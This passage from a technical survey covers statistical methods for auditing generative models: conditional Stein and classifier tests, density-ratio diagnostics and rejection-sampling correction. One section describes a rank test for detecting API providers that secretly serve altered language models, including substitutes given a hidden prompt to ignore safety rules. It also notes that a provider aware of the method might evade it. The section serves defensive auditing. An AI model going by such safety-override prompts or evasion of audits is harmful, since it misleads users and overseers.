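In the experiments, all the tests rejected a correct model no more than about 5% of the time, as intended. When a small error was spread over all inputs (the target's mean was x + 1, while the samples' mean was 0.1x² + x + 1), D had more power than a variant that measures the misfit at a few chosen inputs. The variant did better on a local error, where the target's variance rose from about 1 to 11 near one point and the samples' variance stayed at 1. The variant used 30% of the data to find the inputs where the misfit was easiest to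 detect, and the rest for the test.

This version of the test needs numerical outputs and a differentiable density. Matteucci and Kalinke removed that restriction in *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (October 2026). Their framework adds a kernel on the inputs to a kernel Stein discrepancy for ordinary distributions, which allows conditional tests on discrete sets and on curved spaces such as spheres.

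For discrete outcomes, differences replace derivatives. The auditor arranges the outcomes in a cycle, such as A, B, C and back to A. For any function h, the quantity

h(previous outcome) − h(y) × f(next outcome)/f(y)

has mean zero under the target. In the three-outcome example, let h be 1 for B and 0 for the others. The quantity is then 0 for A, −0.2/0.3 = −2/3 for B, and 1 for C. Its averages are

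target: 0.3 × (−2/3) + 0.2 × 1 = 0

generator: 0.3 × (−2/3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.1.

The formula uses only ratios of target probabilities, so an auditor who knows just the relative weights 5, 3 and 2 gets the same result. It divides by f(y), so every outcome must have a positive target probability. The auditor therefore has to count malformed answers separately.

Matteucci and Kalinke prove that their statistic, too, is zero only when the two conditional distributions agree at almost every input, again assuming rich enough kernels and finite averages. They tested the statistic on pairs of angles that describe the shape of a protein and on orderings of six items, with a single number between −1 and 1 as the input. They compared it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between two samples' averages of the same function, over a family of smooth functions. To apply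 MMD, they drew outputs from the target for half of the inputs and compared these input-output pairs with the other half of the data.

Both tests rejected correct models about 5% of the time. They had similar power when the target's concentration was always five times that of the samples. When the target used the wrong concentration only with probability 0.2, the Stein test was more powerful, and MMD barely detected the error in the orderings. The running times were similar. Jitkrittum and colleagues had also found MMD weaker when the target differed from the samples, and attribute this to the information lost when random draws replace a known density.

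### Targets known only through samples

If a target has no usable formula but the auditor can sample from it at any input, the auditor can draw inputs from a single distribution and send each one to either the target or the generator. Because the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, the conditional distributions agree at almost every input exactly when the joint distributions of (x, y) agree. Any ordinary two-sample test on the (x, y) pairs will therefore work. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Conditional Distribution Equality Testing Framework using Deep Generative Learning*, warn against comparing the outputs alone, since the outputs can have the same distribution even when the pairs do not.

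A classifier two-sample test suits complicated inputs and outputs. The auditor labels each pair "target" or "generator", trains a classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are equal and the groups are the same size, the expected accuracy is 50%. The best achievable accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance between the joint distributions. (The classifier's predicted probabilities also give an estimate of the density ratio.)

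In the two-input example, a classifier given only U can't exceed 50% accuracy. One that is also given the input can label a pair "generator" when U is above 0.5 at the input with density 2u, or below 0.5 at the other input. It is right for three quarters of the generator's pairs and half of the target's, for an accuracy of 62.5%. With 200 held-out pairs, a test at the 5% level detects the difference from 50% about 97% of the time. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because a poorly trained classifier also scores about 50%.

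The same approach works when the target is known only through paired data, such as patients and their outcomes, as long as the auditor can call the generator. The auditor splits the data in half, calls the generator at the inputs of one half, and compares the resulting pairs with the recorded pairs in the other half. Using every input in both groups would give larger samples, but they would not be independent, as many two-sample tests require.

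### Learned generators

Sometimes the auditor can't call either source, for example because the provider has withdrawn the model, and has only a log of input-output pairs from each. The inputs in the two logs may follow different distributions. An ordinary two-sample test on the pairs could then reject because the inputs differ, even if both sources have the same output distribution for each input.

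Zheng and colleagues solve this by training a substitute for one of the sources. They fit a neural network to the larger dataset, so that it can produce an output for any input, and split the smaller dataset in half. The network generates new outputs for the inputs in one half, and a classifier test compares these pairs with the other half. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the test's power approaches 1 as the samples grow. They train the network on the larger dataset because it has to be accurate, since its errors can lead the test to find a difference between sources that are the same.

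In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce the effect of such errors by training a generator on each dataset and applying it to the inputs of the other. At each input, they take the difference between a function of the real output and the same function of the generated one. They multiply a difference from one dataset by a difference from the other, and by a weight that depends on the two inputs. The test statistic is the largest average of these products across a family of functions and weights.

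If the sources are equal and the learned generators are perfect, each difference has mean zero. Imperfect generators shift these means, but the mean of the product shifts only by roughly one error times the other. With 10,000 pairs per dataset and errors of 0.1, this shift is about 0.01, similar in size to sampling variation. Each error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, for the test to reject at the intended rate in large samples. The two datasets must also cover the same range of inputs. When the sources differ, the errors no longer multiply, and poor generators can keep the test from detecting a weak difference.

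In simulations with 1,000 pairs per dataset, the test with learned generators wrongly rejected equal conditional distributions 3.0% to 7.8% of the time at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues compared it with four versions of an earlier test that estimates density ratios. With 100 input variables whose distribution differed between the datasets, two of the four versions made this error 40% and 53% of the time.

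The new test's power varied widely. In the same setting, it detected a doubling of the noise's standard deviation 31% or 49% of the time, depending on the type of generator, and it almost always detected a tripling. But for a small shift in the mean with five input variables, its power was about 20%, while the best version of the earlier test reached 100%. An auditor who expects a simple kind of error should therefore use a test designed for it.

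The test is more useful when the error is in how several outputs relate to each other. Gao and colleagues divided photographs of faces into groups with similar age distributions and similar gender distributions, but older people were more often men in one group and more often women in another. A test of gender given the photograph had almost no power to distinguish these groups, while a joint test of age and gender rejected in nearly every repetition.

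### Ranking a model API against a reference copy

Companies that sell access to an open-weight language model may secretly serve a cheaper or altered version. The target here is the advertised model, which the auditor can run because anyone can download its weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one call to the provider per prompt.

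For each prompt, the auditor gets one response from the provider and 100 from the reference copy, and scores each response. The score is the average logarithm of the response's token ranks, where rank 1 is the most probable token at that position under the reference copy, rank 2 the next most probable, and so on. For example, a four-token response with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1 scores ln(2)/4 ≈ 0.17. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose this one because it best separated the models' responses.

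The auditor then finds the share of the 100 reference scores that are below the provider's score, breaking ties at random. This is an estimated probability integral transform, so if the provider serves the advertised model, the shares are approximately uniform between 0 and 1. The auditor pools the shares from all n prompts, sorts them as r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₙ, and applies the Cramér–von Mises test:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

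This statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected distributions along the whole range, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power on three small open-weight models, using 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and responses of up to 30 tokens. They varied the share of calls that went to a substitute model from 0 to 1 and averaged the power over this range. A test that rejected 5% of the time regardless of the share would score 0.05. The substitutes included quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save money, and models with a hidden prompt telling them to ignore safety rules.

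| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Hidden prompt (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.873 |

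All three tests used 100 calls to the provider. The MMD test compared the text of the responses, with ten calls at each of ten prompts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used the same scores as the rank test but pooled them without ranking them within each prompt. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others, and this variation probably masked the small changes caused by quantisation. None of the tests reliably detected 8-bit models.

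Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial services. The rank test rejected two providers' versions of Llama in 96% and 99% of trials, and one provider's version of Gemma in 31%. For the same models on a different type of chip, it rejected in 6% to 9% of trials, so an audit should allow for small hardware differences. MMD rejected one version of Mistral in every trial, compared with 19% for the rank test. The provider had removed the space at the start of each response, and when the researchers put it back, MMD's rate fell to 21%. The missing space counts as an error only if the target includes formatting.

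One call per prompt makes the audit look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider is less likely to spot it and switch to the real model. However, Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knows the method and uses the real model for prompts likely to produce unusual scores. The test also reduces each response to one score, so it can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

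Pooling the shares brings back the cancellation problem, because a substitute could pass if its responses score higher than the reference copy's on some prompts and lower on others. With 100 prompts, the test rejects more than 99% of the time if the share has density 2u at every prompt, but only 5% of the time if the density is 2u for a random half of the prompts and 2(1 − u) for the rest. The auditor can guard against this without extra calls by recording the prompt with each share and checking whether the shares differ between, say, coding questions and casual conversation.

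## The density ratio as a diagnosis

After a test rejects a generator, the density ratio r = f/g shows how the outputs are wrong, which the rejection alone does not. The ratio is above 1 for outputs the generator produces too rarely and below 1 for those it produces too often, so the auditor can see whether the outputs are too high, too varied or short of one kind of answer. For numerical outputs, the auditor can plot the ratio as a curve and summarise it with a few coefficients. For images and other complicated outputs, the auditor has to train a model to estimate the ratio, and the estimates can be badly wrong.

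### The contrast density

Fix an input x and let G(y) be the generator's cumulative probability at y. Then u = G(y) is the output's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, with the generator's median at 0.5. The contrast density is the density ratio at rank u:

d(u) = f(G⁻¹(u)|x) / g(G⁻¹(u)|x).

Substituting u = G(y) gives d(G(y)) = f(y|x)/g(y|x), and therefore

f(y|x) = g(y|x) × d(G(y)).

Multiplying the generator's density by d thus gives the target exactly, as long as the generator covers the target's support.

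The contrast density d is the probability density of G(Y) when Y follows the target, because G(Y) is at most u with probability F(G⁻¹(u)|x), whose derivative is d(u). The auditor can therefore estimate d by drawing from the target and finding each draw's rank among the generator's outputs. The qDIV test ranks the generator's outputs under the target instead, so its averages describe g/f.

In the three-outcome example, d is a step function. It equals 0.83 for ranks from 0 to 0.6 (outcome A), 1 from 0.6 to 0.9 (B) and 2 from 0.9 to 1 (C). The areas under the steps are the target probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

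For continuous outputs, Mukhopadhyay and Wang write d as a series in the Legendre polynomials from the smooth test:

d(u) = 1 + c₁Leg₁(u) + c₂Leg₂(u) + c₃Leg₃(u) + …

These polynomials are standardised and uncorrelated under the uniform distribution, so multiplying both sides by Legⱼ(u) and integrating leaves only one coefficient:

cⱼ = ∫₀¹ d(u) Legⱼ(u) du = E[Legⱼ(G(Y))], where Y follows the target.

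The cross terms also vanish when (d − 1)² is integrated, so

∫₀¹ (d(u) − 1)² du = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

Changing the variable back to y turns the left side into the chi-square divergence, so each squared coefficient is one part of that divergence. Ordered categories need different polynomials, built from the middle rank of each category, and three categories need only two of them. If A, B and C are ordered grades, the coefficients are 0.26 and 0.22. Their squares add up to 0.117, the chi-square divergence calculated earlier.

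Each coefficient is the conditional mean of Legⱼ(G(Y)) given x, where Y follows the target f. An auditor who can compute f can find this mean by numerical integration, and one who can sample from f can average over many draws. The auditor still has to estimate the ranks G(Y) from the generator's own samples. With 1,000 of these and a nearly faithful generator, each coefficient has a chance error of about 0.03. If the target is known only through pairs (x, y), the auditor can estimate the conditional mean by regression.

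### Reading the coefficients

The first four coefficients correspond roughly to familiar kinds of error:

| Coefficient | Aspect | A positive value suggests that the generator's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Location | are too low |
| c₂ | Scale | are too concentrated |
| c₃ | Skewness | have too short a right tail relative to the left |
| c₄ | Tails | have tails that are too light |

These readings agree with older rank tests. Mukhopadhyay and Wang prove that when several groups are compared, the first coefficients reproduce the Kruskal-Wallis test for differences in location, and the second reproduce Mood's test for differences in scale. Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values. In cholesterol data from 39 quails on four diets, an ordinary analysis of variance detected no difference in means (p = 0.345), while the rank coefficients indicated differences in both location and scale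 at the 10% level.

An analysis of liver enzymes shows how to read a fitted series. For patients with a given level of one enzyme, the initial guess was that the logarithm of another followed a Gaussian with mean 3.35 and standard deviation 0.5. The fitted contrast density was 1 − 0.72 Leg₂ + 0.10 Leg₃. The large negative coefficient on Leg₂ means that the Gaussian is too wide, and the small positive coefficient on Leg₃ means that the real values are skewed to the right.

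It is safer to look at the curve as well as the coefficients. Mukhopadhyay and Wang found that the contrast density for films with a particular opening revenue had two peaks, because the films split into two groups with different later earnings. No single coefficient describes such a split, and an auditor who relies on the usual label for the fourth coefficient, "tails", could look in the wrong part of the distribution.

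### A Gaussian generator and a two-peaked target

The butterfly data provide an example with a known answer. At x = 2, the target is an equal mixture of N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), and the generator follows a single Gaussian, N(0, 2.55²). (The earlier test of these two distributions had their roles reversed.) The true ratio is

r(y) = 2.55 × exp(−2 − 0.423y²) × cosh(2y).

The density ratio is 0.35 at y = 0, rises to about 1.83 near y = ±2.36, and falls towards zero in the tails. The generator produces too many outputs near zero and in the far tails, and too few around the two peaks.

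Mukhopadhyay and Wang estimated the coefficients by regression and obtained

d = 1 − 0.20 Leg₂ − 0.47 Leg₄.

With v = 2u − 1, this becomes 0.695 + 4.617v² − 6.169v⁴. The curve has the right general shape, with two peaks and a dip between them, but its largest value is only 1.56. It is also negative for |v| > 0.936, which covers the outer 3.2% of the generator's outputs on each side (those beyond ±4.73).

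The exact coefficients are about 0.01 for Leg₂ and −0.56 for Leg₄. These two terms account for 96% of the chi-square divergence of 0.327. The table compares the true ratio with the fitted series and with the series that uses the exact coefficients.

| Output y | True ratio | Fitted series | Exact coefficients, same two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| ±1.72 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
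| ±2.36 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| ±3.27 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| ±4.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| ±5.00 | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.09 |

Most of the error near zero comes from the estimated coefficients. Mukhopadhyay and Wang estimated them by nearest-neighbour regression, with 15 neighbours in their main analysis. An average over 15 points would have a chance error of nearly 0.2 in the second coefficient. An auditor who can compute the target avoids much of this error. But even with the exact coefficients, the series is negative over the outer 2% on each side, because a short polynomial series cannot follow a ratio that flattens out near zero.

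A density ratio cannot be negative, and a negative value cannot serve as the probability of keeping an output. A rejection step would discard every output beyond ±4.73. The target puts only 0.3% of its probability there, so little is lost here, but for a target with heavy tails the same mistake could remove outputs that matter.

The simplest remedy is to clip the series by setting negative values to zero and dividing by the new area under the curve, here 1.026. Multiplying the generator's density by the clipped series reduces its total variation distance to the target from 0.25 to about 0.10. With the exact coefficients, the distance would be about 0.03.

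Another remedy is to put the polynomials in an exponent:

d(u) = exp(a₀ + a₂Leg₂(u) + a₄Leg₄(u)),

with a₀ chosen to make the area 1. This function is positive everywhere. If the auditor chooses a₂ and a₄ so that the coefficients are again −0.20 and −0.47, the curve peaks at about 1.87, close to the true 1.83. However, the corrected distribution is at a distance of about 0.12 from the target, slightly worse than with clipping. With the exact coefficients, the exponential form also gives about 0.03. Both remedies therefore deal with the negative values, but accurate coefficients matter more.

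An exponential form also works for numerical outputs with several dimensions. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, models the logarithm of the ratio when one distribution is known through the slope of its log density and the other only through samples. This matches an audit in which the target has an unknown normalising constant. In one dimension, the model is

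log(g/f) = −(h′(y) + h(y)s(y)) + constant,

where s is the slope of log f and the method learns the function h. The expression in brackets is the one from Stein's identity, so its mean under the target is zero. For a target N(0, 1) and a generator N(μ, 1), the right choice is h = μ. Since s(y) = −y, this gives log(g/f) = μy plus a constant, which is correct. It also has a direct interpretation, because moving every target draw by μ produces the generator's distribution. Liu notes that an earlier version of this method modelled the ratio itself as a linear function, which could become negative away from the samples, just as the polynomial series does.

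### Learning the ratio with a classifier

Images have no natural order and so no ranks. The auditor can instead use a classifier like the one in the two-sample test, trained on equal numbers of outputs from the target and the generator. Let D(y) be its probability that y came from the target. For the best possible classifier,

D = f/(f + g), and so r = D/(1 − D).

For outcome C in the three-outcome example, D is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3, which gives the correct ratio of 2. With unequal sample sizes, the auditor must also multiply this ratio by the number of generator samples divided by the number of target samples.

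The formula magnifies errors when D is close to 1. If the classifier reports 0.99 instead of 0.95, the estimated ratio rises from 19 to 99. Estimating the ratio therefore requires accurate probabilities, whereas a two-sample test only requires the classifier to guess right more than half the time.

Ding, Wang and Welch (2019), in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, discuss two methods that reuse a classifier from the generator's own training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a "discriminator", a classifier trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. The trained discriminator may be far from the best possible classifier, and for some kinds of GAN its output isn't a probability. One of the methods therefore converts the discriminator's scores into probabilities, using a simple regression fitted on held-out real and generated images.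 This calibration makes the scores right on average, but it can't separate images that have the same score and different true ratios. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) likewise accepts such scores as ratio values only after separate calibration checks.

Ding and colleagues train a network to estimate the ratio directly, using features from a pretrained image classifier. They found that a common least-squares loss is unsafe for this purpose because a flexible network can memorise the training images and lower the loss without limit, by giving generated images ratios near zero and real images ever larger ones. An auditor can look for this problem by checking whether the estimated ratio averages about 1 over new outputs from the generator, provided the generator covers the target's support.

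### When the distributions barely overlap

Small differences in many dimensions can add up to a very large ratio. Suppose the outputs are lists of 100 independent numbers with variance 1, and the generator's mean is 0.5 too high in each position. The best classifier is right 99.4% of the time. For a typical draw from the target, log r is about 12.5, so the ratio is about 270,000. Almost no sample from either distribution has a moderate ratio, and a classifier gives nearly the same score to samples with ratios of 10,000 and 1,000,000.

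Researchers call this problem the "density chasm". According to *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026), it takes many samples to tell a good estimator from a poor one when most ratios are extreme, and a reliable bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence can require exponentially many. The problem may not be apparent from the fit. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* points out that a least-squares fit still returns numbers in regions with no training data, but these are extrapolations.

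One response is to build a path of intermediate distributions between the generator and the target, so that neighbouring distributions overlap well and the estimate is more stable. The log ratio is then the sum, or integral, of the small changes along the path. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes the numerical integration in existing methods as computationally intensive and proposes an approximation that needs only one step.

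The auditor can check for poor overlap before trusting an estimate. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends comparing histograms of the estimated log ratio for samples from the two distributions. If the histograms barely overlap, the distributions probably share little support and the individual ratio estimates are unreliable.

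### A ratio between 0 and 2

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, avoid infinite values by comparing the target with an equal mixture of the target and the generator:

relative ratio = f / (½f + ½g) = 2r/(1 + r).

This ratio lies between 0 and 2, and equals 1 where the two densities agree. In the three-outcome example, it is 0.91 for A, 1 for B and 1.33 for C. When the sample sizes are equal, the ratio is twice the best classifier's probability D. Xu and colleagues estimate it with a different loss, which works better when the sample sizes differ.

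The relative ratio is bounded, which keeps plots and averages stable but compresses large ratios. An ordinary ratio of 100 becomes 1.980, and one of 1,000 becomes 1.998. Correcting the generator requires the ordinary ratio, and converting back to it magnifies small estimation errors when the ratio is large. The relative ratio is therefore better for diagnosis than for correction.

Xu and colleagues first applied the density ratio to two generators of handwritten digits. Their overall score was the squared Hellinger distance between the real images and an equal mixture of real and generated images, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.293. The score was 0.277 for a variational autoencoder and 0.135 for a GAN. The individual ratios showed that the GAN produced too few 1s and 6s.

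They then examined DDIM, a diffusion model that generates celebrity faces. Its images look realistic, but 159,719 of 160,000 had a relative ratio below 0.1026, the lowest value for any real image. A rule that labels everything below 0.1026 as generated would therefore be right for every real image and 99.8% of the generated ones. Xu and colleagues interpreted the wide range of values as good coverage, but if the rule worked equally well on new images, the total variation distance would be at least 0.998, and DDIM would almost never produce images from the region that contains the real ones. Some of this separation may be due to memorisation, since the analysis used the training images. The network may also have detected traces in the pixels that people don't notice, because Xu and colleagues deliberately compared raw images instead of extracted features.

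To explain the differences, they regressed the ratio on 40 labelled attributes of the real faces. The label "5 o'clock shadow" was most strongly associated with images that DDIM produced too rarely. They interpreted this as difficulty with shadows on the face, but the phrase normally means beard stubble. A regression like this can direct the auditor to an attribute, but someone still has to look at the images.

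### Trees with credible intervals

A single estimated ratio doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025) address this in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* with decision trees, which divide the outputs into boxes and assign a number to each box. Their model sums many small trees to get log w, where w estimates the square root of r. They fit the trees by minimising the "balancing loss".

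average of 1/w over the target + average of w over the generator.

The loss is smallest at w = √r, where the two averages are equal. In the three-outcome example, both averages are 0.989, so the loss is 1.978. Setting w = 1 everywhere, which assumes the two distributions are the same, gives a loss of 2.

A classifier can be biased when one sample is much larger than the other. Boosting, the usual way of fitting many trees, starts from a probability of 1/2 and stops early to avoid overfitting. With 9,000 draws from the target and 1,000 from the generator, the correction for sample size turns that starting point into a ratio of 1/9. The balancing loss averages over each sample separately, so its natural starting point is a ratio of 1.

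To measure uncertainty, Awaya and colleagues treat the loss as if it came from a likelihood and draw many sets of trees that fit the data well. These draws give a 95% credible interval for log r at each output. An interval entirely above zero suggests that the generator produces that output too rarely, and one entirely below zero suggests too often.

A test of the method used simulated data with 20 dimensions and 5,000 samples from each distribution. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated log ratio for three kinds of difference: a shift of the whole distribution, a shift of one component, and a change in one component's spread.

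| Method | Whole shift | Component shift | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian trees | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.165 |
| Boosted trees, balancing loss | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.128 |
| Boosted classifier | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Same classifier, calibrated | 0.488 | 0.160 | 0.534 |
| KLIEP (kernel method) | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.547 |
| uLSIF (kernel method) | 0.602 | 3.422 | 0.546 |

Calibration made the classifier much worse here, so an auditor should check its effect on held-out data. When the spread changed, the credible intervals contained the true log ratio less often than they should have. But they rarely gave the wrong sign, so they were more reliable about whether an output was too common or too rare than about the size of the error.

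Awaya and colleagues then compared real gut bacteria data with the output of four generators. Each observation gave the relative abundance of 123 kinds of bacteria. MB-GAN, a GAN designed for such data, did best: the intervals included zero for 38.1% of its generated observations and 50.4% of the real ones in the test set. The method still found a difference at the rest. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove a match, because scarce data make the intervals wide.

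To check for false alarms, Awaya and colleagues split the real training data at random into two groups, so that the true log ratio was zero everywhere. All 411 intervals at the test observations contained zero. With exact 95% coverage, about 20 would miss zero on average, although the errors at different observations are not independent. The result is reassuring, but this is an easy case because the model's starting assumption is that the log ratio is near zero. The method also has trouble with poor overlap and with more than a few hundred dimensions. They suggest reducing the number of dimensions first or comparing one group with a mixture of the two, as the relative ratio does.

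### Correcting the shape at each input

When the input varies, the auditor may want to know which errors depend on it. Mukhopadhyay and Wang regress each polynomial on the inputs and measure how much of its variance the inputs explain. For 39,644 online news articles, they first fitted a model of each article's average popularity. The spread of the remaining errors still changed strongly with the article's features, but their asymmetry and long tail changed little.

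Zhao (2021) noted that earlier tests of conditional densities could reject a model without showing how it was wrong at a particular input, and developed a local diagnostic plot. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, turned this into a method for both diagnosis and correction called Cal-PIT. (A later version of the paper has the title *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration*.) It requires paired data from the target and a continuous numerical output. The method learns the cumulative version of the contrast density,

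H(u|x) = P(G(Y|x) ≤ u | x) = ∫₀ᵘ d(t) dt.

For each pair (x, y), the method computes the rank G(y|x), draws several random thresholds between 0 and 1, and records whether the rank is below each one. A regression of these records on the input and the threshold then estimates H for every combination of the two. If the generator provides only samples, the rank is the share of its samples for x that are at or below y.

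A plot of H against u is a diagonal line when the generator matches the target. If the curve is above the diagonal, the target's draws have low ranks, so the generator's outputs are too high. If the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, the outputs are too spread out. H also gives the corrected cumulative distribution, H(G(y|x)|x).

The correction requires the generator to cover the target's support and the density ratio to stay below a bound K. The mean squared error of the corrected distribution is then at most K times that of the regression. In simulations where a hidden group gave the target two branches, Dey and colleagues compared 90% prediction sets from their method, Cal-PIT, with those from three conformal methods, which guarantee coverage only on average over the inputs. With at least 2,000 data points, only Cal-PIT consistently had the right coverage across the inputs.

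They also applied the method to galaxy distances, starting from a model that gave every galaxy the same distribution regardless of its image. Such a model can pass a test on pooled ranks. Even from this starting point, the correction recovered distributions with several peaks for individual galaxies.

Cal-PIT can correct samples by moving each output to the target value with the same rank, so none are discarded. An auditor who knows the target can do this without the regression, by replacing y with F⁻¹(G(y)|x). In the Gaussian example, an output of 0.65 has rank 0.6 and moves to 1.16, while an output of 5.00 has rank 0.975 and moves to 3.64. This works well for numerical outputs such as forecasts or distances. Text and images can't be moved along a scale in this way, so an auditor who wants to keep the generator's own outputs has to select among them.

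## Correcting the samples by rejection

An auditor who knows the density ratio can correct the samples by rejection, as long as the generator covers the target's support. John von Neumann introduced the method in 1951, according to *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016).

### The algorithm and its proof

For an input x, let M be the largest value of the density ratio r(y) = f(y|x)/g(y|x). The auditor repeats three steps:

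1. Request an output y from the generator.
2. Draw a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Keep y if U is at most r(y)/M, and otherwise discard it.

The proof that the kept outputs follow the target takes three lines:

P(y comes up and the auditor keeps it) = g(y|x) × r(y)/M = f(y|x)/M

P(the auditor keeps an output) = Σ f(y|x)/M = 1/M

P(y, given that the auditor kept it) = [f(y|x)/M] / [1/M] = f(y|x)

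For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves the general version for any number of dimensions.

The second line gives the acceptance rate, 1/M, so each kept output takes M calls on average. The proof also works for any constant larger than M, so an auditor who is unsure of the largest ratio can choose a high value, which only increases the number of calls.

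In the three-outcome example, M is 2. Out of 1,000 calls, the auditor can expect:

| Outcome | Generated | Ratio r | Chance of keeping | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.83 | 0.417 | 250 |
| B | 300 | 1 | 0.5 | 150 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |

The 500 kept outputs have the target shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The auditor discards half of the Bs, even though the generator produced B at the right rate, because rejection can't add Cs and can only raise their share by removing other outputs. Collecting 200 corrected outputs takes about 400 calls, give or take 20. For the single Gaussian and the two-peaked target, M is about 1.83 and the auditor keeps 55% of the outputs.

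An auditor may also want to correct a log that has one output per input and no way to replace rejected outputs. The auditor must then use the same bound for every input, at least as large as the largest ratio at any of them. Suppose the generator is faithful at half the inputs (M = 1) and follows the three-outcome example at the other half (M = 2). With separate bounds, the auditor would keep every output from the first group and half of those from the second. The kept outputs would follow the correct distribution at each input, but the second group's share of the log would fall from a half to a third.

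### Mukhopadhyay and Wang's sharpening procedure

Mukhopadhyay and Wang start from a finite set of s "weak" samples that a black-box model has returned for x. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Treat the weak samples as a distribution that gives each of them probability 1/s.
2. Pick one of them, y, at random and draw U.
3. Find the rank u of y among the weak samples. Keep y if the contrast density d(u) is greater than U times the largest value of d, and otherwise discard it.
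4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are s kept values.

The contrast density is the density ratio as a function of rank, so this is the same algorithm, except that the candidates come from a stored set instead of new calls.

The only demonstration uses the butterfly data. Mukhopadhyay and Wang took the y values of all points with x between 0 and 4 as weak samples and sharpened them towards the two-peaked distribution at x = 2. A histogram of the sharpened values follows the true density closely.

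This is thin evidence. One histogram doesn't show how often the procedure works, and it comes without a test statistic. The weak samples also came from a window of the data rather than from a model. Such a window is easy to correct because it is centred on the right input and already contains both peaks. If the x values were spread evenly over the window, the true ratio would never exceed about 1.64, and exact rejection would keep 61% of the values. A trained model can make much worse errors, including leaving out one of the peaks.

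Drawing from a stored set also repeats values. When the auditor asks for s sharpened values from s weak ones, at most about 63% of the weak values appear on average, and the rest of the output is repeats. This roughly doubles the variance of the counts, so a three-category chi-square test at the 5% level would reject even a perfect correction about 22% of the time. The auditor can avoid the problem by making a new call for each candidate. If that is impossible, the auditor can go through the stored set once, accepting or rejecting each value, which yields about 61 independent values from 100 weak ones in this example.

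Later papers use the same idea to correct a model's formula. *Density Sharpening* (Mukhopadhyay, 2021) fits a negative binomial distribution to the yearly number of major earthquakes from 1900 to 2006 and multiplies it by an estimated ratio. Only one of the ratio's first ten coefficients (0.20) exceeds the cut-off of 2/√n, which is 0.193 for 107 years. Even if the original model were right, at least one of ten coefficients would be that large about a third of the time, so the correction may be fitting noise. *Abductive Inference and C. S. Peirce* (2021) applies the method to measurements from 1872, and *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) presents it as a way for decision-makers to revise a model they already use.

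### When the bound is too low

An auditor might set the bound below the largest ratio, either by mistake or to save calls. Let M′ be the lower bound. The rule becomes "keep y with probability r(y)/M′, or always if that is above 1", and the kept outputs follow a distribution proportional to

g(y|x) × min(r(y)/M′, 1) = min(f(y|x), M′g(y|x)) / M′.

The shares are still in the right proportions wherever r is at most M′. Outputs with a larger ratio remain too rare.

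With M′ = 1.5 in the three-outcome example, min(f, 1.5g) is (0.5, 0.3, 0.15), which sums to 0.95. The auditor keeps 0.95/1.5 = 63% of the outputs, and the three outcomes occur among them in proportions (0.526, 0.316, 0.158). The total variation distance from the target falls from 0.1 to 0.042. Removing the rest of the error requires lowering the acceptance rate to 50%.

Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, give the auditor a budget of K calls per kept output on average and look for the acceptance rule that brings the kept outputs closest to the target. They prove that, for a finite number of outcomes, the truncated rule is optimal when M′ is chosen to use the whole budget. The same rule is optimal for a large family of measures, including total variation and the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences.

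The example shows why. If the auditor keeps at least one output in K, no rule can multiply any outcome's share by more than K. Keeping 63% of outputs means K = 1.58, so C's share can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.158, 0.042 short of the target. The truncated rule reaches this limit.

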